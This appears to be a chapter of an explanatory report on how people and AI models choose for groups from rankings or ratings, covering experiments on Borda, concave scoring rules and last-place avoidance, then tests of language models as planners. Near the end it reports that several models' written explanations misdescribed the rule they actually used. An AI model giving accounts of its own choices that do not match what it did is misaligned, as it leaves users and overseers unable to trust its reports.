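It matched half of the randomly choosing simulated planners with inverted rules, but hardly any real planner fitted one. Among the ordinary rules, it most often matched the simulated planners with the supermajority and unanimity rules, which produce many ties and so fit a wide range of choices. The simulated planners did not cluster at Borda or near-antiplurality.

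Real planners also fitted their rules far better than simulated planners did. On average, they behaved as if they had chosen at random on 1.7 of the 17 profiles. A random choice agrees with a rule a third of the time, so this means roughly one visible departure from a rule that has no ties. Forty-two percent of real planners never departed from their rule. The simulated planners behaved, on average, as if they had chosen at random on almost eight profiles. Their average was below 17 because, with so many rules available, some rule always agrees with part of a random sequence.

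In a stricter test, the researchers left out one profile at a time, matched each planner to a rule using the other 16, and used that rule to predict the planner's choice in the omitted profile. A correct prediction earned one point, or a share of a point if the rule produced a tie.

| Basis for the prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| If planners chose at random | 0.333 |
| Rules shuffled between planners | 0.762 |
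| Each planner's own rule | 0.853 |
| Highest possible for this mix of rules | 0.921 |

Even another planner's rule predicts a planner's choices well, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing what planners in general do. Using the planner's own rule adds 0.09 points out of a possible 0.16. People therefore differ from one another in a stable way, but a designer who knew only the distribution of rules could predict most choices.

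Laziness is an equally poor explanation. Plurality takes the least effort of any rule, because it only requires counting first places, yet almost nobody used it. Planners also considered the workers' interests. In three of the 17 profiles, one option wins by majority and also has the best set of places, and between 93 and 99 percent of planners chose it.

### Rules missing from the list

The best of the 22 rules could still describe people's choices poorly if many people followed a rule not on the list. Ambuehl and Bernheim therefore looked for groups of planners whose choices were closer to each other's than to any listed rule. Their algorithm uses the choices of a few planners as starting points. It assigns every other planner to the nearest starting point, or to a listed rule if one is at least as near. It then replaces each starting point with the most common choices in its group, and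 repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

The largest group outside the list had 19 members, just under 5 percent of the planners. Their choices matched antiplurality except in the profile just described, where that rule picks an option that nobody ranks first. The next largest group had seven members. Even when the researchers allowed for ten groups outside the list, those groups included only 12 percent of planners in total, and three of them had one member each.

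The list undercounted Condorcet's followers because it contained only one Condorcet extension, which treats all three options as tied when there is a cycle. Someone who always picks the Condorcet winner but has firm views about cycles would fit it badly. Adding every possible extension raised the share of planners who fitted a Condorcet extension to 10.6 percent, although part of the increase arose because a longer list matches more people by chance.

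Profiles with four options give a cleaner test, because a Condorcet winner can then have a worse set of places than one of its rivals. In one such profile, two workers rank the options ABCD, and the other three rank them BACD, BCDA and CDAB. A beats every other option by three votes to two. A and B each have two first places and one last place, but B's other two places are both second, while A's are a second and a third. No scoring rule that gives each rank more points than the one below it can pick A.

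On this profile, 69 percent of planners chose B and 21 percent chose A. On a second profile of the same kind, the shares were 72 and 21 percent. Only 11.6 percent of planners chose the Condorcet winner both times, though this is more than expected by chance.

Some of that minority were probably not thinking about head-to-head votes. More than a third of them said that B was as good as A, which is what someone counting only first places would say. Only about half of them made choices consistent with a Condorcet rule on two of the three-option profiles that test for one. Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that between 6 and 7 percent of planners used some Condorcet rule. Even fewer chose as a plurality runoff would, with only 1.2 percent picking the runoff winner in both of two further profiles designed to detect this.

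### Did the display steer planners?

A person who sees how many workers rank each option first, second and last may count places, while a person who sees the head-to-head results may count votes. The result could therefore depend on the layout of the screen. Each planner saw one of three layouts, assigned at random:

- A column for each worker, with the options in order from best to worst.
- A grid of options and ranks, with the workers in the cells.
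- A grid of workers and options, with the ranks in the cells.

In all three, planners could highlight parts of the table and rearrange it. They could also hide an option to see only how each worker ranked the other two. To find a Condorcet winner, a planner could hide each option in turn and count the votes.

The main result, that concave rules were common and runoffs rare, held in every layout. Of the two leading rules, the Borda rule was more common in the first and third layouts, and near-antiplurality in the second. This may be because the second layout, a grid of options and ranks, has a separate cell for the workers who rank an option last, so an empty last-place cell stands out. The layout seems to affect how strongly people avoid last places, so a designer who uses such an experiment to set s should test more than one layout.

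The comparison does not rule out that a screen showing "C beats B by three votes to two" would have produced more majority choices. None of the layouts displayed head-to-head results until the planner hid an option, and the researchers suspected that the two grids made places easier to see than votes. Still, the planners knew how to find these results because they had practiced hiding options before they began, and with three options they could see every contest in three clicks.

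### Is it only the last place that people dislike?

A concave rule is not the only way to describe planners who favor compromises. They might think of ranks as equally spaced, like Borda, but subtract something extra whenever a person gets their last choice. With three options, the two descriptions are mathematically the same. Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second 1/2, and a last place −d. On the standard scale, the middle score is then

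s = (1/2 + d) / (1 + d)

A penalty of d = 1/2 gives s = 2/3, and a suitable penalty can reproduce any s between 1/2 and 1. None of the 17 three-option profiles can distinguish between the two accounts.

With four options, a last-place penalty differs from a fully concave rule. The penalty affects only the bottom rank, whereas the concave rule also makes the step from third to second larger than the step from second to first. Ambuehl and Bernheim compared the two on the profiles they had designed to detect runoffs. In the first profile, two workers rank the options A, B, C, D, and the others rank them B, C, D, A; D, A, C, B; and D, C, B, A. In the second, two workers again rank them A, B, C, D, and the others rank them C, B, D, A; D, A, C, B; and D, B, C, A.

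| Option | Places in first profile | Chosen by | Places in second profile | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 first, 1 second, 2 last | 26% | 2 first, 1 second, 2 last | 20% |
| B | 1 first, 2 second, 1 third, 1 last | 39% | 4 second, 1 last | 62% |
| C | 2 second, 3 third | 31% | 1 first, 4 third | 14% |
| D | 2 first, 1 third, 2 last | 4% | 2 first, 1 third, 2 last | 4% |

C is the only option that nobody ranks last. About 64 percent of planners had taken the concave side in three-option profiles. If they did so because they disliked last places, the researchers reason, at least 64 percent should avoid both A and B here. But 64 percent chose A or B in the first profile, and 82 percent did in the second.

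That argument does not rule out the rival account, because a planner can dislike last places and still choose B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four ranks, B has 8 points and C has 7. Subtracting half a point for each last place would still leave B ahead, and C would win only if the penalty were more than one point per last place.

Comparing the two profiles gives a stronger argument. Every option has the same Borda total in both (8 for A and B, 7 for C and D) and the same number of last places. Someone who counts equal steps and subtracts a fixed penalty for each last place would therefore choose the same option in both profiles, unless two were tied. Yet B's share rose by 23 percentage points, and C's fell by 17. Borda planners, for whom A and B tie, may have switched between those two, but this wouldn't explain the fall in C.

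A concave rule, which values the step from third to second more than the step from second to first, predicts both changes. Between the first profile and the second, B's first place and third place become two second places, which raises its score. The reverse happens to C, which lowers its score. The evidence comes from only two profiles, but the same 405 people answered both, and the shift is large. It suggests that planners value a good middling outcome in itself, as well as disliking last places.

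The strongest form of last-place avoidance is also less common when there are more options. In the two four-option profiles that test for Condorcet rules, nobody ranks C last, so a planner who always minimized last places would choose C, but only 10 percent did in one profile and 6 percent in the other. With three options, 29 percent were willing to overrule four workers to spare one their last choice. C was a less attractive compromise in the four-option profiles, however, because three workers ranked it third in one and four did in the other. For three venues, an assistant with s = 0.9 would match a substantial minority of planners. If it extended that rule to ten venues by giving almost full points to every rank except the last, it could book a place that most of the group ranked ninth, and these results give no reason to think that many people would choose that way.

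## Why do people weigh last places heavily, and does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Planners who choose a compromise may be guessing from the ranks how strongly people feel. They might believe that people usually like their second choice almost as much as their first and strongly dislike their last, in which case booking B for the five colleagues does the most good in total. Or they may care about ranks as such, and think it bad to leave someone with a last choice even if that person would hardly mind. An agent that copied these planners would need to know which explanation is right because, as an earlier section explained, the two call for different responses to new evidence about how strongly people feel.

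### Withdrawing an option

Ambuehl and Bernheim looked for signs of the first explanation by removing some of the options their Zurich students could choose from. In one profile, one worker ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them A, C, B, and the other three rank them B, A, C. Most workers rank B first, but one ranks it last, while nobody ranks A last. With all three options available, 63 percent of planners chose A and almost none chose C.

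Later, the planners saw the same rankings with new symbols but could no longer choose C. This time 57 percent chose A, a fall small enough to be due to chance. In another round they saw only two options, which stood exactly as A and B do when C disappears from the rankings, with two workers on one side and three on the other. Under 1 percent sided with the two. The researchers made the same comparison with two other profiles:

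| Rankings | Withdrawn | Option tracked | Share with full menu | Share with ranks still visible | Share with ranks hidden too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ABC, 1 ACB, 3 BAC | C | A | 63% | 57% | 0.7% |
| 1 ABC, 3 CBA, 1 BAC | A | B | 75% | 64% | 0.7% |
| 2 ABCD, 1 BACD, 1 BCDA, 1 CDAB | D | B | 69% | 67% | 37% |

The first two rows end in the same figure because both reduce to the same two-option question.

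The collapse in the last column was expected, because every scoring rule agrees with majority rule when there are only two options. A planner with any s above 1/2 would therefore choose A from the full list in the first row and B from the pair. The column before it is more informative. Most planners stayed with A after C was withdrawn, whereas a planner who wanted to spare people the worst available option would have switched to B, since anyone who doesn't get the better of two options gets the worse one. C's position therefore still mattered to most planners, although nobody could receive C.

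Ambuehl and Bernheim think planners judged the other options by comparing them with C. Four of the five workers rank C last, so it is probably a bad option. Nobody prefers C to A, but one worker prefers even C to B, which suggests that B would make that worker quite unhappy.

However, concern for ranks could produce the same result. A planner might care about places on the worker's original list, where B is still somebody's last choice after C is withdrawn. The test therefore shows that most planners don't simply count places among the available options, but it doesn't show why they keep using the original places. Some planners did switch, since the compromise in the second row lost 11 percentage points when the researchers withdrew A, more than chance would explain.

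In the third profile, two workers rank A below D, but only one ranks B below D. Without D, A and B have the same set of places, and A beats B by three votes to two. Most planners then chose A.

These results are relevant to the earlier case where venue A turns out to be fully booked. Most of the Zurich planners behaved as if they would keep the original rankings instead of deleting A and rescoring the other two.

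### What planners thought the jobs were worth

A more direct test is to ask planners how strongly they think people feel. The students guessed the workers' average reservation wage, the lowest pay for which someone would do a job. They guessed it for the jobs that workers ranked first, second and third out of three drawn at random. They did this five times, for workers in different cities, and could lose 3 francs of a 30-franc payment for every dollar they were off. Ambuehl and Bernheim asked for these guesses after the students had made all their choices, so that they wouldn't start thinking about money while choosing.

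The guesses imply a middle score. Suppose a planner thinks workers would do their favorite job for $4, their second choice for $5 and their last choice for $8. Getting the favorite instead of the last choice is then worth $4 to a worker, and getting the second choice instead is worth $3. A planner who wanted the highest total value in dollars would therefore use s = 3/4.

The researchers compared this implied score with the middle score that best fitted each planner's choices. If planners simply maximized total dollar value, and their guesses measured their beliefs perfectly, a planner whose implied score was 0.1 higher would also have a fitted score 0.1 higher, for a coefficient of 1. Across the job choices and a set of political choices described below, the coefficient was 0.168. So when one planner's implied score was 0.3 higher than another's, the fitted score was only about 0.05 higher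 on average.

The link is clearer in the political tasks, where the coefficient was 0.210. For the jobs alone it was 0.104, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Ambuehl and Bernheim suggest that students know more about political attitudes than about how much online workers dislike various tasks, so their guesses about jobs contain more error. Random error in the guesses pulls the coefficient toward zero, so the true link is probably stronger than 0.168, though we don't know by how much.

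Planners who would give up more of their own pay to benefit the workers used more concave rules, and s differed by about 0.08 between the least and most altruistic planners. Risk-averse planners also tended to use more concave rules, though the evidence for this is weaker. They may have imagined being one of the five workers without knowing which. Choosing between options would then be a gamble over ranks, and a cautious person would give something up to avoid the worst outcome.

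### Stable rules and unstable beliefs

The same students also decided which political party should receive a donation. Ambuehl and Bernheim could therefore check whether a planner who favored compromises in decisions about jobs also did so in decisions about parties, and whether the planner's beliefs about how strongly people felt were similar in both settings.

Planners who used higher middle scores for jobs also tended to use higher ones for parties. A planner whose middle score for jobs was 0.1 higher than another's had one about 0.064 higher for parties, a coefficient of 0.638. The coefficient between the scores that planners' beliefs about intensity implied for jobs and for parties was −0.074, which is indistinguishable from zero. If those beliefs were the whole explanation, the rules planners used in the two settings should have been unrelated too.

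The guesses contain some information, because they predict choices to some extent. Planners whose beliefs differed more between the two settings also tended to change their rules more, in the direction the beliefs implied, with a coefficient of 0.137. A skeptic could still object that the guesses are too noisy to reveal stable beliefs, and Ambuehl and Bernheim accept that noise would hide some of the connection.

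So neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. People who cared only about ranks would have no reason to adjust their rules to their beliefs about wages. If they were only estimating intensity, they would not use the same rule in settings where their estimates had nothing in common. The abstract of the 2024 revision reaches the same conclusion, that ranks matter both in themselves and as evidence of utility. How much each explanation contributes remains uncertain, because measuring beliefs better would probably raise the share that beliefs explain.

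### Legislators who expected second choices to be worth little

An experiment with German politicians gives stronger evidence that beliefs about money are not the main reason for choosing compromises. For *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (2023), Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments, and 423 responded. Each legislator acted for five citizens who had ranked three political foundations, and chose which foundation should receive €30. One foundation has links to the trade unions, one campaigns against wasteful public spending, and one promotes a market economy. The legislators saw only a letter in place of each foundation's name, so they could not favor the one they agreed with.

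The legislators also estimated how much citizens would pay to send the donation to, or keep it from, the foundation they ranked first, second or last. The 238 who answered in full gave averages of €17.85 for a first choice, €6.36 for a second and −€0.71 for a last. These figures imply a middle score of about 0.38, well below Borda's 0.5 and toward plurality's 0. A planner who added up these amounts for the five colleagues would value C at about €52, A at €34 and B at €32.

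The legislators chose quite differently from what their own estimates implied:

| | If they had maximized total willingness to pay | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's favorite | 64% | 41% |
| Compromise | 30% | 56% |
| Third option | 6% | 3% |

These legislators believed that the gap between first and second choices was larger than the gap between second and last choices, yet they mostly protected people from getting their last choice. They were therefore not just maximizing money value.

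Something other than concern for ranks could still explain the pattern. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that legislators estimated how strongly citizens felt and then gave extra weight to those who did badly, like the planner in an earlier section who adds up logarithms of utilities. The researchers fitted a rule that raises each citizen's utility to a power before adding. A power of 1 leaves the utilities unchanged, and a lower power favors equality. Their estimate was 0.74 with a standard error of 0.34, which doesn't exclude 1 and is too imprecise to show much about how strong the preference for equality is.

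The estimates may be rough. The researchers did not pay for accurate estimates, because sending money to elected representatives could look like bribery. A legislator might also think willingness to pay is a poor measure of what a donation means to someone.

### From jobs to parties

In the Zurich students' political tasks, five Swiss citizens had ranked parties, and the planner decided which party would receive 30 francs. Symbols again hid the parties' identities. The citizens came from a pool with equal numbers from the left, right and center, so planners couldn't guess which party was which from its popularity.

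When Ambuehl and Bernheim classified both sets of choices using the same seven three-option profiles, the share of planners with a concave rule was 13.6 percentage points lower for parties than for jobs. The share using the Borda rule was higher for parties. The share using a group of rules that are indistinguishable on these profiles, including plurality and Condorcet's rule, was also higher, by about 6 points.

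Beliefs about intensity don't explain the shift, because the average middle score was still about 0.13 lower for parties after allowing for each planner's beliefs. Majority rule may seem more fitting in politics, though the experiment didn't test this.

Even so, planners' choices about jobs predicted their political choices well. On the accuracy scale from the previous section, where random choices score 0.333, a planner's rule for jobs scored 0.758 at predicting their choices about parties. A rule based on the planner's other political choices scored 0.759, although it drew on only six choices instead of 17. Rules assigned at random, in the proportions found for jobs, scored 0.653. An assistant that learned a person's attitude to compromise from shift schedules could therefore use it to help predict how that person would want a budget divided, but it might need to lower s somewhat.

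### Americans, Swedes and elected politicians

Students may choose differently from other people, so Ambuehl and Bernheim ran a shorter version of their experiment with 805 Americans and 712 Swedes of voting age. Each planner allocated $20, or 170 kronor in Sweden, to one of four charities on behalf of five people from the same country. The charities were Doctors Without Borders, Unicef, Oxfam and the International Fund for Animal Welfare. Planners knew there was a 10 percent chance that one of their profiles belonged to a real group.

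The researchers picked the United States and Sweden because their political traditions differ, and Sweden has a much larger welfare state. Yet Americans and Swedes used very similar mixtures of rules, and the differences were not statistically significant. Concave rules were common in both countries. In the two four-option profiles that separate Condorcet's rule from scoring rules, only 8.0 percent of Americans and 5.8 percent of Swedes picked the Condorcet winner both times, compared with 11.6 percent of the students choosing jobs.

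These samples are better for comparing countries than for measuring the exact share of people under each rule. With only seven three-option profiles, one or two careless choices can change which rule a person is classified under. About 44 percent of the American sample was also over 65, and the researchers' weights corrected for gender, race and party preference but not for age.

The Americans and Swedes also compared two imaginary candidates for national leader. Most citizens either loved or hated the first, while the second was nobody's favorite but acceptable to most. About 80 percent of respondents thought the second better represented the will of the citizens. People with more concave rules were only slightly more likely to choose the second, so answers to a survey question about candidates are a poor guide to the middle score a person would use.

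The German legislators, whose job is to choose for others, showed much the same pattern as the students. When three citizens ranked one foundation first and two ranked it last, around three-quarters of legislators chose a compromise that everyone ranked first or second. When the options were jobs, students did so 86 percent of the time. When four citizens favored one foundation and only one ranked it last, a quarter of the legislators chose the compromise, compared with 29 percent of students. Ambuehl and colleagues classified 73 percent of the legislators as following a scoring rule, and 82 percent of those (about 60 percent of all legislators) as following a concave one.

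Politicians from centrist parties had higher middle scores than those from parties further left or right. This link became statistically uncertain once the researchers allowed for age, education, experience and state, so it is less certain than the general preference for compromise. On average, no party's members gave clearly more weight to first places than to last ones. Years in parliament made no measurable difference.

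Only 16.3 percent of the legislators invited took part, and older legislators and those with university degrees were more likely to respond. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not correct for any unmeasured interest in compromise that made some legislators more willing to answer.

More than a thousand members of the German public faced the same choices, and their decisions did not differ significantly from the legislators'. However, the public underestimated how often both politicians and other citizens would choose a compromise, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A designer who asks people what others would want may therefore get too majoritarian an answer, and should instead observe what people choose.

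### What other experiments add

The 2005 study by Ayça Kara and Murat Sertel had little chance of finding this pattern. It compared Condorcet's rule, Borda's rule and the majoritarian compromise. Under the majoritarian compromise, an option wins if more than half the group ranks it first. If there is none, the planner counts first and second places together, and continues down the ranks until some option has majority support. All three rules select C for the five colleagues, so none of them can account for the 61 percent of students who chose B in that case. Kara and Sertel's participants also made only hypothetical choices, which gave them less reason to think hard about the people who would be worst off.

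Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe (2010) studied bargaining between people who learned how the others ranked the outcomes. Ambuehl and Bernheim consider its results consistent with their own evidence that people treat a rank as a clue to how much someone cares. But bargainers have their own interests to protect, so they may agree on a different outcome from the one a disinterested planner would choose for them.

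Planners can also work from ratings instead of ranks. In experiments on television for groups, the computer scientist Judith Masthoff showed people several viewers' ratings of a set of programs and asked what the group should watch. Two simple rules for such ratings are:

- The additive rule picks the program with the highest sum of ratings.
- The least-misery rule picks the program whose lowest rating from any viewer is highest.

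For the five colleagues' invented utilities, both rules choose B when it is a good compromise, worth 80 to everyone. When B is a poor compromise, worth only 20 to everyone, the additive rule chooses C, which has a total utility of 300 against B's 100. The least-misery rule still chooses B, because A and C are each worth nothing to at least one colleague.

Masthoff's participants paid attention to average ratings but also tried to avoid programs that someone would hate, without consistently following either rule. When choosing several programs, they tried to give each viewer something to enjoy. Like the Zurich results, this shows concern for whoever does badly. It also suggests that people have this concern even when they don't have to guess how strongly others feel, since Masthoff's participants could see the ratings. But a planner choosing a series of programs can make up for one viewer's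 bad evening with a better one later, which the Zurich design prevented.

In experiments with money, nothing has to be inferred from ranks. Brown and Cason (2024), in *Local Inequality and Own Rank Preferences*, gave participants unequal earnings and let each of them move money between two other people. Most transfers reduced inequality by moving money from the highest earner to the lowest. This shows that people were willing to help the lowest earners when the amounts were known, but the person who is worst off need not be the one who gets their last choice, as in the example of the colleagues with allergies.

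The design also doesn't make participants choose between helping the worst off and raising the total, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Participants had a personal stake, since a transfer between two others could change their own place in the ranking. Researchers disagree about whether people especially dislike being in last place themselves. Ambuehl and Bernheim cite some experiments that found such an aversion and another that didn't, and they distinguish this aversion from a planner's wish to spare others their last choice.

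Ambuehl and Bernheim note that in other experiments with known payoffs, people tend to choose the highest total when they decide behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which position they will occupy. Their role differs from that of the legislators, which may explain why the two groups' choices seem to conflict. A person behind the veil is weighing their own chances, and a high total means a high average payoff. A planner who will not be affected has to decide how much one person may lose for another's gain.

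Ambuehl and Bernheim also cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, Clayton Featherstone's work on matching markets, in which a central body assigns people to slots and nobody pays for one. Featherstone found that policymakers often judge an assignment by how many people received their first choice, second choice and so on, and sometimes adjust the results to improve those numbers. This supports the finding that people think in terms of places more than head-to-head votes, but it doesn't show that they weigh last places more than first ones.

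### Untested groups and higher stakes

Ambuehl and his coauthors ran all their experiments in Switzerland, the United States, Sweden and Germany, which are rich democracies. The experiments don't show what people would choose in countries with different political institutions or stronger norms of deference to a majority or an elder. The groups always had five members and, with one exception, three or four options. An assistant choosing among ten venues for thirty people would be well outside this range.

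The stakes were also small. At worst, a worker had to do a tedious job for $15, or a citizen saw a modest donation go to an organization they disliked. Higher stakes could make people weigh last places more heavily, if a last choice meant a dangerous posting or a long separation from family, or less heavily, if protecting one person meant that four others gave up something important.

Planners chose for strangers they would never meet and did not have to explain their choices. A manager choosing for a team may favor compromises more strongly, because one furious colleague is harder to work with than four mildly disappointed ones, or follow the majority, because that choice is easier to defend.

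The planners also knew nothing about the options except how people ranked them, so ranks were their only clue to how strongly people felt. An assistant that knows which venue is a steakhouse and which colleague is a vegetarian has much better clues. Ambuehl and Bernheim leave open whether people with such information would use it instead of ranks or alongside them.

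## Do AI systems weigh first and last choices as people do?

No study appears to have given an AI system only a group's rankings and worked out which scoring rule fits its choices. No one seems to have repeated Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment with a language model as the planner, either. We therefore don't know whether an AI chooser (an AI system acting as the planner) has a middle score near the median Zurich student's 3/5 to 2/3, or any stable middle score.

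The existing evidence is indirect. A few researchers gave models rankings but set them a different task. Most gave them numerical ratings, which show how much each option matters to each user. A middle score substitutes for that information, so a model's choices with ratings don't reveal its middle score, s. They can still show whether models choose consistently, whether different models choose alike, and whether they protect the person who fares worst.

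### Experiments with rankings

In the nearest experiment, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds. The model wrote a political statement for each voter and ranked all 100 statements as that voter would. The researchers then gave a GPT model 20 of the statements and had it select one for the whole group. In one version, they also gave it 20 of the voters' rankings of those statements.

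They judged each selection by a standard that protects minorities in proportion to their size. A group with 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives to it. A statement's score is the amount by which that requirement would have to rise before no group could block it, so zero is best. These are the averages over six topics:

| Method of selection | Average score |
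|---|---|
| Rule that lets voters eliminate what they like least | 0.0005 |
| Borda | 0.0026 |
| GPT model, statements only | 0.0073 |
| GPT model, statements and rankings | 0.0148 |
| Random | 0.0180 |
| Plurality | 0.0337 |

The model's score was about twice as bad when it was given the rankings as when it was given only the statements, and far worse than the score of the Borda rule, which used only the rankings. On two topics, the Electoral College and healthcare, the model did worse than a random pick. Plurality, which counts only first places, also did worse than random on both, so the model may have been counting first places too. But it may just as well have failed to keep track of a table of 400 entries. Either way, this experiment gives no sign that the model protects people from options they rank low more than the Borda rule does.

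The model's own idea of a good compromise may also have influenced the results. In another test, Chooi and colleagues had it write new statements for an all-conservative group. Even when it had the voters' rankings, its statements on abortion scored 0.20, slightly worse than the 0.18 for a random statement. An experiment to measure how a model weighs ranks therefore has to hide what the options are, as the Zurich experiment did by using symbols.

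Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI. The models received rankings of abstract items and had to divide the items among people, so each person could receive something different. When they composed an allocation without a specified goal, they used the standard textbook algorithm for that type of problem. When they picked from a menu of finished allocations, they chose the utilitarian one much more often than the one that algorithm would produce. In such problems, "utilitarian" usually means the lowest total of ranks, which treats every step down a person's list as equally bad, as the Borda rule does. The same model can therefore appear to follow different principles depending on whether it writes an answer or selects one.

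Another of their tests is more relevant to the middle score. The models were shown one person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. If one bundle contains the person's first and tenth choices and the other contains the second and third, the ranking doesn't show which bundle the person prefers. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when the other bundle held 20 items, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

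A person would have such preferences if each item were worth twice as much as the next one down. Three options would then be worth 4, 2 and 1, which makes s equal to 1/3, between plurality and Borda. Other values would also fit the answers, and a model may treat five colleagues' venues differently from one person's bundles. Still, these models filled in missing information about intensity without being asked, by giving great weight to the top of the list. If an assistant did the same with venues, it would favor first choices more than most people do.

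### Two users who rate five options

Most of what we know about current commercial models as planners comes from tests that use ratings. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model was given two users' ratings of five options and had to recommend one option for both. In 1,200 of the 2,000 cases, the additive rule (highest total) and the least-misery rule (highest minimum) favored different options. Half of these cases used random ratings from 0 to 10, and the other half real film ratings from MovieLens.

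When nobody specified who should decide how to combine the ratings, GPT recommended an option in 93 percent of the 1,200 cases, Qwen in 96 percent and Claude in 98 percent. When a user told the model not to make that decision, GPT still recommended an option in one case, and Qwen and Claude never did. Instead, the models nearly always explained which option would win under each approach and asked which approach to use. When a user delegated the decision, all three models always recommended an option.

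The models still made some recommendations when instructed not to decide. If both users had the same favorite, GPT always recommended it, Claude did so in 98.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 83 percent. When the users had different favorites but the two rules agreed on a winner, Claude made a recommendation in 65 percent of cases, Qwen in 20 percent and GPT in 1 percent.

When the models did choose, they differed widely in how often their recommendations matched each rule. The figures are the percentages of recommendations that matched the additive rule. Almost all the others matched least misery.

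| Model | Random ratings, nobody specified | Random ratings, model told to decide | Film ratings, nobody specified | Film ratings, model told to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

Claude protected the less satisfied user most often. With film ratings, it did so in nearly three-quarters of cases unless it was told to decide. Telling the models to decide moved Claude and Qwen toward the additive rule but moved GPT away from it when the ratings were random. The reason is unclear because the prompt that told them to decide also asked for a short explanation, and having to justify a choice may change it.

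It would be a mistake to read these percentages as the weight each model gives to the worse-off user. In one of Du's cases, the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

When told to decide, GPT and Qwen chose C, and Claude chose D. Moving from C to D lowers the total rating by 2 points and raises the lowest rating by 3. A planner who adds w times the lowest rating to the total would therefore pick D when w is above 2/3. If each point gained in the lowest rating lowered the total by more, the planner would need a higher w to agree with the least-misery rule.

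The additive share therefore depends on which cases the researcher includes, just as the share of Zurich students who chose the compromise ranged from 25 to 86 percent across ten profiles. GPT's share may have fallen from 95.5 to 55.6 percent partly because, with the film ratings, it could help the less satisfied user with less loss to others. Researchers could check this by estimating w from each model's individual choices.

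The same case shows why these results don't translate into a middle score. Suppose the assistant had only the order of the ratings. The first user has B and D tied at the top, then E, C and A. The second has C first, then A and D tied, then B and E tied. The Borda rule gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the five places, and tied options split their points equally. It would pick D, with 6 points to C's 5, although C has the higher total rating. A model that always maximizes total ratings could have almost any s when it has only rankings, because its choice would then depend on its estimate of the gaps between ranks.

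Least misery has a closer counterpart in maximin on ranks, the rule a model would be using if it treated ranks as ratings and then applied least misery. For five people and three venues, that rule corresponds to a middle score above 4/5. But no one has shown that the models that protect the lowest rating also avoid last places when they see only rankings. Du's cases also involve only two users, so they have no majority for the planner to overrule and leave out the conflict between three people and two that divided the Zurich students.

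Some of the variation was chance. When Du repeated 250 cases with identical wording, GPT's choice changed in 8 percent of them, Qwen's in 10 percent and Claude's in 20 percent. Presenting the same numbers as a choice of restaurant changed 15 percent of GPT's choices, 18 percent of Qwen's and 20 percent of Claude's. A travel version gave similar figures. So the setting somewhat affected GPT's and Qwen's choices, while most of Claude's changes would probably have occurred anyway.

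The models could do the arithmetic. In a separate test on 250 cases, Du told them which rule to apply, and all three picked the right option every time under both rules.

### Larger groups and smaller models

Three studies by one team at Maastricht University used larger groups and smaller open models that can run on an ordinary computer or a single server. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four models random ratings by four users of 25, 50 or 75 unnamed items. Each model had to produce a list of ten recommendations for the group and explain it. The researchers compared the lists with those of several rules, including "most pleasure", which ranks items by the highest rating that any one user gave. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, with the top of the list counting most. With 25 items, the scores were:

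| Model | Additive | Most pleasure | Least misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | **0.92** | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Mistral NeMo | **0.89** | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 | **0.95** | 0.77 |
| Phi-4 | **0.91** | **0.91** | 0.79 |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Llama, Mistral and Phi mostly resembled the additive rule, and Gemma mostly resembled the most-pleasure rule. The differences between columns are modest because the rules often recommend the same items. But the least-misery rule fitted every model worst at every list length, even when the comparison included a fourth rule, which counts how many users rate an item above a threshold. If the models shared people's concern for whoever does badly, one would expect least misery to fit best.

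However, the models may have found least misery hard to apply. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), the same researchers described a rule to four small models and tested whether they could apply it to 1,000 invented groups. Across the models, accuracy was 82 percent for most pleasure, 62 percent for the additive rule and 58 percent for least misery. Least misery requires finding each item's lowest rating and then comparing those ratings, while most pleasure only requires finding the highest number in the table. A weak model might therefore use the easier rule without giving pleasure more weight than misery, although the two studies tested different versions of Gemma.

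Errors rose with the size of the table. Phi-4, the best of the four, was nearly perfect on groups with up to 80 ratings but correct only 57 percent of the time on groups with 50 items. Three worked examples in the prompt raised this to 85 percent. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right 53 percent of the time when the prompt listed ratings by item, but only 24 percent when it listed them by user. These failures shouldn't much affect an assistant with five colleagues' rankings of three venues, which have just 15 entries, but they would matter for a department of 40 people choosing among ten venues.

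The models' explanations did not reliably describe how they chose. Between 74 and 84 percent of Gemma's explanations described averaging the ratings, but its lists fitted most pleasure better than averaging at two of the three lengths and equally well at the third. With 25 items, 76 percent of Llama's explanations appealed to popularity without defining it. With 75 items, 64 percent of Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity, though the items had no names or features that could make them diverse. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar mismatch in larger models. They used another model to identify the aim of the written reasoning, and the chosen allocation often failed to achieve that aim. An agent's statement that it "balanced everyone's preferences" is therefore weak evidence about the rule it used.

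### Do models favor the total more than people do?

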